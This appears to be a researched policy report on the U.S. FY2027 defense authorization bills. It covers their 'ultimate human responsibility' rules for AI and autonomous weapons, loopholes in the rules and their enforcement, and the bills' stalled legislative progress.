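The committee's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, ensure that it is legal, and understand the weapon's operational context. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would also need fail-safes for manual control and records of how they selected targets, and that the Pentagon would have to test them against an enemy who adapts. The bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

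O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Kelly's provision would effectively override the revision of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered. A statute would outrank the directive, so Hegseth could not remove the statute's requirements by rewriting Pentagon policy. But it wouldn't necessarily preserve an approval step, because an operator's ability to stop a weapon may be enough to satisfy the definition. How the definition applies to a drone that nobody can reach is also unclear. A strict reader could say that no one can supervise it, while a looser one could count the limits the commander set before launch as supervision.

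The ban on lethal force has a similar weakness. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill as forbidding such force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", the flexible standard that the directive already uses. But the ban allows no waiver, whereas Slotkin's separate bill would let the secretary waive its ban in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than a human operator doing similar work.

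Enforcement would depend heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would check that weapons behave as expected. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the law needs more specific rules and accountability mechanisms to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

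The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that an attempt to begin debate in the full Senate on 14 July failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its own bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

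The Senate had not passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the committee's text with the House's bill. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits. A mid-November Senate Appropriations Committee summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the authorization bill by its Senate number, and none of these provisions appears to have become law.

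The two chambers can still negotiate a compromise, and in several recent years they did so without the Senate passing its own version first. Just Security judged in July that some of the AI provisions were highly likely to become law. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress.
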